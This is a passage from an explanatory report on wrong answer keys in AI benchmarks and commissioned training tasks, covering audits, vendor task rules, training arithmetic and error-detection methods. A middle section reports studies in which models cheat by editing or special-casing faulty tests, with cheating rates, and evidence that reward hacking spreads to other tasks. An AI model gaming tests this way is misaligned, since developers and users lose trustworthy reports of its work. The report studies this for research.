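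Scale AI had the opposite interest, because SWE-Bench Pro is its own benchmark, but its review found even more to fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. Many repairs concerned only the software that runs the tests. But in 141 of the repaired or discarded tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions didn't state. In one task, which involved listing the applications on a Mac, the instructions led two systems to report "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample".

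The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, or all but four. Newer models account for some of that improvement. Still, among 27 repaired instructions, Dan and colleagues found 18 whose original versions every system they tried had failed. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18.

### Regrading six physics benchmarks

Physics benchmarks also gave low scores to models that many physicists found very capable. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026) describes how a team based mainly at Yale had experts check the apparent errors on six of these benchmarks to find out why. Three of the six consist mostly of exercises and exam problems. Experts wrote the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and liquids) and CritPt (on research-level problems).

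On four of the benchmarks, the experts reviewed only the questions on which the original grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6-Sol. The model had up to five attempts per question on two of these benchmarks and one attempt on the other two. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the experts reviewed every question they had selected, whether or not the model had failed it. They attributed each error to the benchmark (a flawed question or answer key), the grader (a correct answer marked wrong) or the model.

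| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 failed | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 failed | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
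| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Altogether, the experts traced 194 of 308 cases, or 63%, to errors in the benchmarks. But for the last two benchmarks, that count includes flawed questions on which the grader may have marked the model correct. On the other four, where every case was a failure, 57% were benchmark errors, 38% were grader errors and 5% were model errors.

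Some of the keys are easy to refute. One question from Humanity's Last Exam asks for the value of this fraction, where the two angles are between pairs of stars:

(1 − cos θ<sub>14</sub>) ÷ (1 − cos θ<sub>34</sub>)

A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither part of the fraction can be negative, yet the answer key was −√2. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer confirmed that the question's author had made an arithmetic mistake in the last step. A question in PRISM-Physics is unfair rather than wrongly keyed, because it asks how long an electron took to reach a detector without giving its speed or the distance. The model replied that no option could be singled out, and the grader marked the reply wrong.

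Grader errors affect a failure screen the same way defective items do, even though the question and key are sound. In one PHYBench problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top, and the solver has to find the rope's tension. The model answered *P* ÷ (3√6), where *P* is the weight of each ball, and the key was √6*P* ÷ 18. These are equal, but PHYBench's grader compares how the two formulas are written, and it scored the answer 0.

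Grading may also explain most of the low scores on CritPt. Its official answers aren't public, so the experts solved the questions themselves. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against their answers on the 56 questions they had selected, before they changed any of them. The published score on all 70 questions was 32.3%.

### How reliable are the corrected physics scores?

For the four benchmarks where the experts reviewed only failures, the reviewers were doctoral students in physics. They could see the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them. Of the 250 failed questions, 196 had two reviewers and 54 had one. The paired reviewers disagreed on 56 questions, which a third review settled. In 22 of those disagreements, one of the two had blamed the model. Even if all 22 had been settled against the model, its errors would explain at most 34 of the 250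 failures, or 14%. That figure could be higher if both reviewers of a question were mistaken, or if the only reviewer was.

The 86 flawed questions in Humanity's Last Exam make up 43% of its 202 text-only physics questions. That share is surprisingly high, since the earlier audit of its physics questions found wrong or unphysical answers in 16 of 99. The Yale team also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions, which probably explains part of the difference.

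The team removed these 86 questions instead of repairing them, so the scores before and after the audit cover different sets. GPT-5.6-Sol had answered 104 of the remaining 116 questions correctly at least once during the audit. If the reviewers threw out some sound questions that were too hard for it, its corrected score is too high. The selection may also favour it over other models, because nobody looked for flawed questions that only its competitors had failed. GPT-5.6-Sol was level with Claude Fable 5 on this benchmark before the audit and led by three points afterwards, although a gap that small could easily be chance.

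CMT-Benchmark gives the best indication of what an audit of failures misses, because the experts reviewed all 50 questions and found 30 flawed. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol gave an accepted answer to 36 of the 50 in at least one of four attempts. An audit limited to the 14 it failed every time would have missed at least 16 of the 30 flawed questions.

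## Commissioned training tasks and what wrong keys reward

A wrong answer key in a benchmark only lowers a model's score, but in a training set it determines which of the model's attempts become more likely in future. AI companies buy a lot of training material. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments, meaning tasks together with the software in which a model attempts them. They describe the market as "largely behind closed doors", and buyers don't publish their contracts, so most of what outsiders know about the rules for accepting tasks comes from firms that recruit experts to write tasks and then advertise the results.

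### What data firms ask of their experts

Turing's *Delivering 1000+ HLE-Grade Math Prompts to Benchmark SOTA Models* describes an order for more than 1,000 mathematics questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam. Two models had to fail every question, and a third model had to fail at least half of them. Only a wrong final answer counted as a failure, so a model that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning passed. Human reviewers then checked the questions in two rounds, using a checklist that included the accuracy of the answer and the validity of the models' failures. Turing delivered the set in less than 30 days. It doesn't report how many attempts each model had or how many answer keys the reviewers corrected.

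iMerit's *Tormenting a frontier model to fail 100% time* reports that mathematicians wrote 600 problems in two weeks with a "100% model reasoning failure rate". They worked against a client's unreleased model and also corrected its reasoning step by step. The firm assessed about 60 candidates and rejected 66% of them. If that left about 20 people, each wrote roughly three problems per working day. iMerit mentions a tool that checked notation and computational accuracy, but no second mathematician who solved the problems.

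*How a leading AI company used Prolific's expert vetting* (Denison, 2025) describes a similar project at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Prolific rejected any question that two or more leading models could solve. Three other contributors then judged each submission's originality, difficulty and clarity, and the elegance of its solution. Denison doesn't list correctness among the criteria, though anyone who read a solution closely enough to judge its elegance would presumably notice some errors.

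The most detailed public rules are on a personal website, which hosts what appears to be a copy of Handshake AI's *Project Proctor Fellow Onboarding Playbook*, with guidance from March 2026. The copy is unofficial and its origin is unconfirmed. It tells authors to write advanced science problems and test them as follows:

1. Model A answers the problem twice. If both answers are right, the author rewrites the problem and tries again.
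2. Model B answers twice, and at least one of its answers must also be wrong.
3. The author confirms that each model made a real error of reasoning, not just a slip in arithmetic or rounding, and explains the error in writing.
4. An automatic test collects further answers, apparently eight. If all four earlier answers were wrong, at least one of the new ones must match the author's.
5. A reviewer approves the task or sends it back.

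A task's author is the first person to decide whether the models really failed. Each week, the three authors with the most approved tasks earn a $600 bonus, and the next three earn $250. A wrong key helps an author win a bonus only if a reviewer misses the error. This is safer than paying for every model failure, but the bonus also rewards speed. According to the guide, the automatic quality checks can be wrong, and authors may resubmit without changes. That is reasonable when a check is mistaken, but it also lets a mistaken author dismiss a correct warning.

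Step 4 blocks a wrong key that no model matches, but it lets through one that models match occasionally. The problem about multiples of 4 or 6, with its wrong key of 41, meets the numerical conditions if three of the four answers are 33 and one is 41. The author must still certify that the matching answer contains no reasoning errors, but an author who forgot the overlap will probably find nothing wrong with a solution that makes the same mistake.

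### The pass rates that buyers want

Other firms also avoid tasks that models never solve. An engineer interviewed in Mindrift's *What does it mean to “break” the model?* (2026) wants the model to fail often but not always, and says task writers find this balance by adjusting a task and watching the model try again. Several people gave Barber and Denain a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, which also rules out tasks that models never solve.

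Buyers also set an upper limit. Chakra's *RL environments are worthless*, by a company that sells training tasks, reports that AI labs generally expect a pass@5 below 30%. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If *p* is the pass rate of a single attempt, this means:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> < 0.30, so *p* < 6.9%

Together, the two sources suggest that buyers want tasks in a narrow range, which the model solves between about 1 time in 50 and 1 time in 14, though the sources may not describe the same buyers. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees preferred a mixture of tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because tasks at 0% can become solvable after some training.

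Such low rates are hard to measure. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, a 73% chance in 64, and a 92% chance in 128. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measurements repeat. They gave a small model 1,023 mathematics problems and listed those it solved no more than 10% of the time. When they made this list twice, with 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63 to 73% of the problems on either list were on both. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem.

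Chakma and colleagues also looked at 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. The model solved 116 of them at least once when given 128 attempts at each. A pass rate of zero over a few dozen attempts is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible.

A low pass rate also doesn't show why the model fails. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Crawford reported that accepted tasks had lower pass rates than rejected ones and took twice as many tool calls. He took the extra calls as a sign of real difficulty, which they may be, but a model can also work for a long time on a broken task.

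Checking a task is expensive compared with its price. Barber and Denain's interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000. A specialist who charges $100 an hour and takes two hours to solve a task would cost $200, as much as the cheapest tasks. Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, explains that labs need many more tasks for training than for evaluation, so they buy training tasks cheaply in bulk and spend more on each evaluation task. This may cost labs more overall. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. If a $200 check caught every defect, the saved computing alone would cover the cost of checking every task once more than about 1 in 12 was defective.

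### One match in sixteen attempts

Under GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, an attempt's advantage depends on how the rest of its group did. A wrong key works as follows in a group of 16:

| Attempts that match the key | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

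If one of 16 answers matches the key, the average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The matching answer gets (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or +3.87, and each of the others gets −0.0625 ÷ 0.242, or −0.26. If the key is 41 and the model answers 33 in 15 attempts and 41 in one, training pushes it slightly away from each correct solution and strongly towards the one that doesn't account for the overlap.

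The model learns nothing from a group without a match, so a wrong key does harm only when an answer matches it, but even rare matches are enough. If the model gives the key's wrong answer 1% of the time, about 15% of groups will contain at least one match. If training repeats the task ten times, there is an 80% chance that it rewards the mistake at least once. Each reward makes the mistake, and therefore another match, more likely.

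Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect. The positive advantages in a group add up to a maximum of 8, reached when half the attempts match the key. When only one attempt matches, they total 3.87, nearly half the maximum. Without the division, that share would be less than a quarter. The division is useful when the key is right, because it lets a model learn from its one success on a hard task. But the algorithm treats a lucky match with a wrong key the same way.

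If a task is ambiguous and the model takes each of two reasonable readings half the time, training rewards the author's reading and penalises the other. The model may learn to guess what this author usually means, which could help with the author's other tasks but not necessarily with a user's question.

### What can produce a match

A model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the key's author. Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems whose keys were wrong answers the same model had produced earlier (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to give those answers. People's mistakes are harder for a model to match, but leading models sometimes matched the faulty keys in Humanity's Last Exam.

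A model can also match a wrong key without making a coherent mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which used ordinary answer keys, examined about 2,000 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with a correct final answer, though an AI model judged the reasoning. If a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning that often, it can presumably reach some wrong keys in the same way.

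Models can also remember text from earlier training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 21% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 4%. Neither model did so for any problem in one set of logic puzzles. This shows only that the models remembered questions, but a model that has seen a published question may well have seen its published answer too, even if that answer is wrong. Newly commissioned tasks should carry less of this risk, unless the author has adapted an old problem.

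If the hidden tests require something the prompt doesn't mention, a model may guess it. In the invented example about duplicate rows, one attempt in 16 might happen to save its result as customers_clean.csv. That attempt gets +3.87, even if its code is no better than the others'. There is little direct evidence of guessing, because it is hard to distinguish from memory, as with GPT-5.2's unexpected passes on SWE-bench.

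The remaining possibility is that the model exploits the grader, making the tests pass without doing what the task asks. Researchers have measured this behavior best, by giving models tests that no correct solution can pass.

### How models behave when the tests are wrong

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of two coding benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. In "one-off" tasks, a test requires a wrong result, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In "conflicting" tasks, the tests require both the right and the wrong result. The models could see and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions. The researchers told the models to follow the task descriptions and not to change the tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

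| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% |
| The same, with an option to report the fault and stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, with looser instructions | 92% |
| The same, with strict instructions to stop and report flawed tests | 1% |

Cheating was much more common on SWE-bench, where tasks involve whole software projects, than on the short problems in LiveCodeBench. The wording of the instructions also affected cheating, though not equally for every model. Under the strict wording, another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated on 33% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The option to stop reduced cheating much more in OpenAI's models than in Claude Opus 4.1.

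When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on SWE-bench fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. This suggests models seldom match a wrong key in this way unless they can see the tests. But a test that contradicts the instructions is almost impossible to guess, whereas a model could guess a natural file or function name.

The SWE-bench rates are somewhat uncertain because the method for making tests wrong sometimes broke them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) dropped 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason, mostly because the altered test file couldn't run or lacked something it needed. Repairing a file that won't run is hardly cheating, so some of the passes may not reflect cheating. But a broken file may also have stopped models that would otherwise have cheated, so the net effect is unclear.

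More recent models vary widely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave models programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna broke the rule 7% of the time. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases (44%). Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case. In all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate had cheated and had its code accepted, it reported the faulty test instead.

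Vaid didn't train the models, so the experiment shows only how they respond to being told what earns acceptance. Within one conversation, though, models that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on the next problem (70%, compared with 32% of those that hadn't). Vaid also cites earlier studies in which models that learned to cheat on some training tasks also cheated on unrelated ones. If that is common, the damage from a faulty test could extend well beyond its own task.

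Models may also be more likely to try cheating on the tasks that a failure screen selects. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of 20 coding tasks, a small sample. More models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of what they could do, which are the tasks that buyers ask for. The two tasks without any cheating attempts were among those with the most consistent results.

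A low cheating rate can still matter when each task is attempted 16 times. If every attempt at every task had a 2.9% chance of cheating successfully, about 38% of the groups of 16 would contain at least one successful cheat. The true share is probably lower, because some tasks are easier to cheat on than others.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Some research from 2025 suggested that the quality of the keys hardly matters. Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model with only incorrect answers as keys, and it came within 5% of the accuracy that the same model reached with correct ones. Wu and colleagues tested when this happens. They trained two models with several kinds of reward, including random rewards, rewards for incorrect answers and rewards for using the right answer format whatever the answer was. The table gives some of their results as percentages of questions answered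 correctly:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 45.2 | 32.5 | 60.4 |
| Correct answers | 71.0 | 62.7 | 38.6 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 32.7 | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 57.0 | 30.3 | 26.4 | 70.0 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 68.8 |

BBH tests multi-step reasoning, and Operation tests problems that use newly defined mathematical operations. Random and incorrect rewards improved Qwen's results in mathematics and Llama's on Operation, but lowered Qwen's on BBH and Llama's in mathematics. Wu and colleagues conclude that such rewards help only where a model is already strong, which they measure by how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts. Memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains, because neither model could reproduce any of the Operation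 problems.

The rule has exceptions. Wu and colleagues also count both models as strong on a set of counterfactual questions, but rewarding incorrect answers lowered both models' scores there. In the two columns where rewarding incorrect answers helped, rewarding the format alone helped almost as much. The incorrect keys probably taught the models very little about the problems, and the training mainly brought out abilities they already had. Rewarding correct answers gave the best result in all four columns.

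Zhu and Kang then checked 20 of the supposedly incorrect keys in the data behind Shao and colleagues' result and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the official key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program didn't recognise the same answer in another form. The same faults make benchmarks mark right answers as wrong. After a fuller check, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the keys and kept 12,769 problems whose keys they were confident were wrong.

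A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the cleaned set of wrong keys scored 8 to 10% lower on mathematics tests than with correct keys, and no better than with a reward for format alone. The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Zhu and Kang also tried five improved training algorithms with half the keys wrong, and none came close to making up the loss. One of them, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the extra weight that this division gives to rare matches can't be the main cause of the loss.

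They got a similar result with real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The test questions came from a separately corrected set, so faulty test keys don't explain the gap. This is probably the best evidence of how much ordinary human errors in training data hurt a model, although an error rate of 62% is far higher than most buyers would knowingly accept.

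### Wrong keys that the model can and cannot match

If wrong keys do harm through matches, keys that a model can't match should do less. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested this with 800 mathematics problems and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced some of the keys with text that the model was very unlikely to produce. In the other, they replaced the same share with wrong answers that the model had just given, so that it was sure to match them. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests and three tests on other subjects:

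| Share of wrong keys | Mathematics, unmatchable keys | Mathematics, matched keys | Other subjects, unmatchable keys | Other subjects, matched keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 in the other subjects. It still improved a great deal from only about 80 good problems when 90% of the keys were unmatchable, but its scores fell when 90% were matched. At 50%, the two kinds of key had nearly the same effect on mathematics.

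Unmatchable keys may also do harm beyond wasting attempts. When Yang and colleagues used 4,000 problems and made half the keys unmatchable, the model had 2,000 good problems but scored only 40.5 in mathematics, below the 44.5 it had reached with 720. One possible reason is that each update drew on fewer useful problems, though differences in training length, or chance, could also explain the lower score.

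Zhu and Kang found that random keys can also be very harmful. When they used whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as keys, the model's accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8% below its starting level. A model will rarely match such a key by chance, and when it does, its answer is nearly always wrong. That would fit the idea that rare matches cause the harm. However, the two experiments used different models, and Yang and colleagues always left at least a tenth of the keys correct.

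### When the errors are concentrated in the hardest tasks

Most of these experiments spread errors across a dataset regardless of difficulty, but a failure screen concentrates them among the tasks that are hardest for models, as the audits in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* illustrated.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training tasks have wrong keys. The hardest 200 tasks contain 20 of them if the errors are spread evenly, but may contain all 100 if the errors are concentrated there. Suppose also that the model solves each sound task in this set 5% of the time and matches each wrong key 1% of the time. In groups of 16 attempts, a sound task then produces at least one match 56% of the time, and a task with a wrong key does so 15% of the time. Among the hard groups that affect training, the share that reward a wrong answer is about 3% if the errors are spread evenly and 21% if they are concentrated.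 Easier tasks dilute this share only until the model solves them every time, because they then stop affecting its training.

But a failure screen also removes the wrong keys that the model matches most readily, so those that remain may do less harm than the keys in Zhu and Kang's experiment, which came from the model's own mistakes. A minimum pass rate then removes many of the keys that the model never matches. The model occasionally matches the wrong keys that are left, and their effect is probably between those of the two versions that Yang and colleagues tested.

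No published experiment appears to have compared spreading wrong keys evenly across tasks with concentrating the same number in the hardest ones. The BIRD errors occurred naturally and may well be more common in difficult examples, but Zhu and Kang didn't vary where the errors fell. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proposes adjusting rewards for known error rates, but it estimates one pair of rates for the whole dataset and leaves rates that depend on difficulty to future work.

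Such an experiment would need a comparison with hard tasks that have correct keys, because these can also be poor training material. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on only the hardest problems lowered three models' average scores by 1.1, 5.8 and 11.2 points, while problems of medium difficulty gave the best results. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examined problems that small models at first solved less than 10% of the time. By the end of training, the models had hardly improved on between 17% and 30% of these problems, even though they had sometimes earned a reward on them. Ensuring that every group of attempts contained one rewarded attempt didn't help, and the rewarded solutions often contained incoherent or wrong steps.

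A wrong key that a model occasionally matches would produce much the same pattern of a few rewards, poor reasoning and little transfer from other problems. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' internal representations of these problems and don't report checking the keys. Wrong keys probably explain only a minority of the cases in the runs that used the MATH dataset, since the 67 models described earlier jointly failed only 5.2% of a sample of MATH-500 problems. Chakma and colleagues also found that models do improve on these problems, at about a third of the rate for other hard problems. If half of the hardest tasks in a commissioned set had wrong keys, developers could easily mistake the same slow progress for a sign of ordinary difficulty.

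## Procedures that keep tasks hard and their keys right

In the running example, the failure screen leaves 47.5 defective drafts and 47.5 sound ones when the model solves 95% of sound drafts. Any further check should remove as many defective drafts and as few sound ones as possible. Keeping the sound ones is often harder, because experts and other models are most likely to get the hardest sound questions wrong.

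### Requiring someone to succeed

One remedy is to require that somebody reach the keyed answer without seeing it, as well as that models fail the task. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes a question only if two experts who didn't write it both answer it correctly, as Land and Bikel (2026) explain in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

Someone reading a finished solution can easily accept a wrong step, but an expert working from the question alone has to make the same mistake unprompted to reach the wrong key. Suppose two experts each solve 60% of the sound surviving questions and match 5% of the faulty keys, and that their results are independent. Both would match the key on about 17 of the 47.5 sound questions and an average of 0.1 defective ones. Keeping only those questions gives an error rate below 1%, compared with 18% for the reviewer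 in the earlier calculation.

However, this throws away nearly two-thirds of the sound questions. If each attempt costs $200, and the second expert tries only the questions the first one solved, each accepted question costs about $1,500. The protection is also weaker when the experts make the same mistakes as the question's author. If both experts agree with the author on the same 20% of the faulty keys, 9.5 defective questions pass along with the 17 sound ones, so 36% of the accepted questions are defective. An ambiguous but otherwise easy question passes a quarter of the time if experts split evenly between its two readings.

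There is little direct evidence of how well this worked for GPQA Diamond. Land and Bikel's error detector, described below, flagged 6 of the 165 questions they tested. They treated all 165 keys as correct because only specialists could judge them, so the 6 flags could be false alarms or real errors.

A model can do the expert's job for less money. For each single task, *APIFlow-Bench* required a model from a lower tier than the one that generated the task to solve it in at least 3 of 10 attempts. If it succeeded less often, another model studied the failed attempts and tried to repair the task. This rule strongly favours easy tasks. A task that the weaker model solves half the time has a 95% chance of passing, but one that it solves 5% of the time has only a 1% chance. In the finished benchmark, 18 of 19 models scored between 88% and 97% on the single tasks.

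The makers restored the difficulty by joining admitted tasks into chains of up to 20. The average pass rate fell from 93% on single tasks to 74% on the longest chains, excluding those from two groups that had many chains no model passed. Hard tasks can therefore be built from easy parts that have already been checked, although the joined task needs its own check.

The minimum pass rates that buyers set for training tasks give weaker protection against wrong keys. A model that matches a wrong key 1% of the time has a 47% chance of matching it at least once in 64 attempts, compared with a 73% chance of solving a sound task at least once if it solves that task 2% of the time.

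The main objection to any such rule is that it removes the hardest sound tasks along with the broken ones. In training methods that choose tasks by pass rate, like the one Bae and colleagues studied, skipping such a task for the moment does little harm, but the model may learn to solve it later. Removing such tasks from a benchmark does more harm, because the questions that no current model can answer are the ones that would measure future models. Setting these tasks aside for a specialist or a later model would be better than deleting them.

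### When every model fails

*APIFlow-Bench* treated complete failure as a reason to investigate. On 18 of its 226 chains, every attempt by all 19 models failed. In all 18, the instructions stated a single goal, but the grader also checked intermediate steps that the instructions never mentioned.

A stored reference solution passes each of these chains, so the makers call them solvable and leave open whether the missing instructions or real difficulty caused the failures. But the reference solution was assembled from the solutions to the individual tasks, so it includes the unmentioned steps. Its passing shows that the grader accepts a correct solution. It doesn't show that a solver could infer the unmentioned steps, and if solvers can't reasonably do so, these chains are unfair.

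The earlier checks missed this fault because they tested each task before the makers joined the tasks into chains. A rule that catches only chains with zero passes also misses some cases, such as one chain with the same fault where 1 of 95 attempts succeeded. The models could ask for clarification or report that they were stuck, but they did so in only 8 of 1,710 attempts at the 18 chains.

The benchmark's makers kept the chains so that it would stay reproducible, and published results with and without them. The average pass rate was 77.0% with the chains included and 83.7% with them excluded. Reporting both figures takes almost no extra work and removes no hard tasks.

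McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a similar alarm on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. They checked the original exam materials for every question that at most one of 15 models had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One of the two questions asked for three sampling methods in order, and the key had swapped "stratified" and "simple random".

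The other flagged questions were truly difficult, depended on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models hadn't seen. The last kind were fair in the original exam but became unfair when the researchers presented the questions one at a time.

Guessing weakens such an alarm on multiple-choice questions. If each of 15 models independently has a 10% chance of picking the answer that a wrong key marks as correct, there is a 45% chance that at least two will pick it, and then nobody rechecks the question.

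If a benchmark has already been screened to keep only items that models fail, the alarm is useful only with models that weren't used in the screening, because the original models failed every item. A newer model will solve some of the sound items that remain, and the items it still fails are the most important to check.

### Automatic searches for wrong keys

Methods for finding wrong labels in large datasets rely on much the same signal as a failure screen. Guo compared the two on ImageNet, using a simple error-finding method that selects the photographs whose labels the 66 classifiers gave the lowest average probability. Guo took as many of these photographs as had survived the strictest screen. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the screen's survivors, and the two sets shared 77% of their photographs. A benchmark author who uses a strict failure screen therefore keeps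 much the same items that a data cleaner would send for correction.

Confident learning is a more elaborate version of this search. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. A model gives a probability for every possible label of an example that it didn't train on. The method uses these probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that number of examples, starting with the lowest margins:

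margin = probability of the given label − highest probability of any other label

If a photograph labelled "tiger" gets 5% for tiger and 90% for cheetah, its margin is −0.85, and the method will probably flag it.

Five crowdworkers then looked at each flagged example or, in the two largest datasets, a sample of them. A label counted as a confirmed error if fewer than three workers thought it was right. On average, this confirmed 51% of the flagged examples, but the share ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound clips.

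For ImageNet, confident learning flagged 5,440 of 50,000 photographs, so workers checked only about 11% of them. They confirmed 2,916 errors and accepted the other 2,524 labels. The later relabelling found nearly twice as many errors, though the two studies defined errors differently. Some of the false alarms across the ten datasets were unusual but correct examples, such as an aeroplane seen from its own cockpit. Deleting everything the method flags would remove these examples, which the author of a hard benchmark wants to keep.

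Finding an error also doesn't supply the right answer. A majority of workers agreed on the method's suggested replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet.

Correcting answer keys alone would have fixed few of the flawed questions that Vendrow and colleagues found when they inspected every question that at least one model failed. In the 14 benchmarks without images, they removed 310 questions because they were badly written and corrected the keys of only 26 others. They don't report what share of the inspected questions were flawed.

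Land and Bikel used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They applied it to answers from 114 models on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using this formula:

chance of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of matching the key is near *c* for the weakest models and near *d* for the strongest. For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each item twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0. If *d* = 0 fits better, stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, and the method flags the item.

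The next table compares the precision of these methods, which is the share of flagged items that a later check confirmed. The last row is for Guo's method of asking two AI models to judge image labels and counting a label as wrong only if both rejected it.

| Method | Items flagged | Precision | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Suspected errors in ten datasets | 51% on average | Crowdworkers |
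| Item response theory | The 200 most suspicious | 95% | An AI model |
| Item response theory | All 874 flagged | 81%, including matters of opinion | An AI model |
| Two AI judges | ImageNet photographs that classifiers got wrong | 86% | Human relabellers |

The two figures for item response theory are the least certain, because Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to decide which keys were wrong. The method flags items on which strong models' answers differ from the key, and GPT-5.4, also a strong model, may make the same mistakes. People who reviewed the top items found that GPT-5.4 identified many real errors but sometimes accepted a key that was only a matter of opinion.

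The method also misses many doubtful items. GPT-5.4 judged about 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged items wrong or debatable, which implies that the method found only a little over half. It can't use items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, so Land and Bikel had to inspect separately the 27 on which that shared answer differed from the key. A simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key, was nearly as good, with a precision of 91.5% on its top 200.

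Precision also depends on how common errors are among the items searched. Guo's two judges had a precision of 86% on photographs that classifiers got wrong, where half the labels were wrong, but 68% on random photographs, where 11% of the labels were wrong. They found 68% of the wrong labels in the first set and 47% in the second. On ImageNet-A, they found one of the 14 labels that the human volunteer had rejected, so a good result on one set of images doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

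All these methods have trouble with the questions that a failure screen is meant to find. If weak models guess and strong ones choose the same plausible wrong option, the pattern of answers looks as though the key were wrong. Land and Bikel think this happened with the six GPQA Diamond questions. The methods are therefore good for deciding which questions people should check first, but not for deleting questions automatically.

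### Working out the answer again

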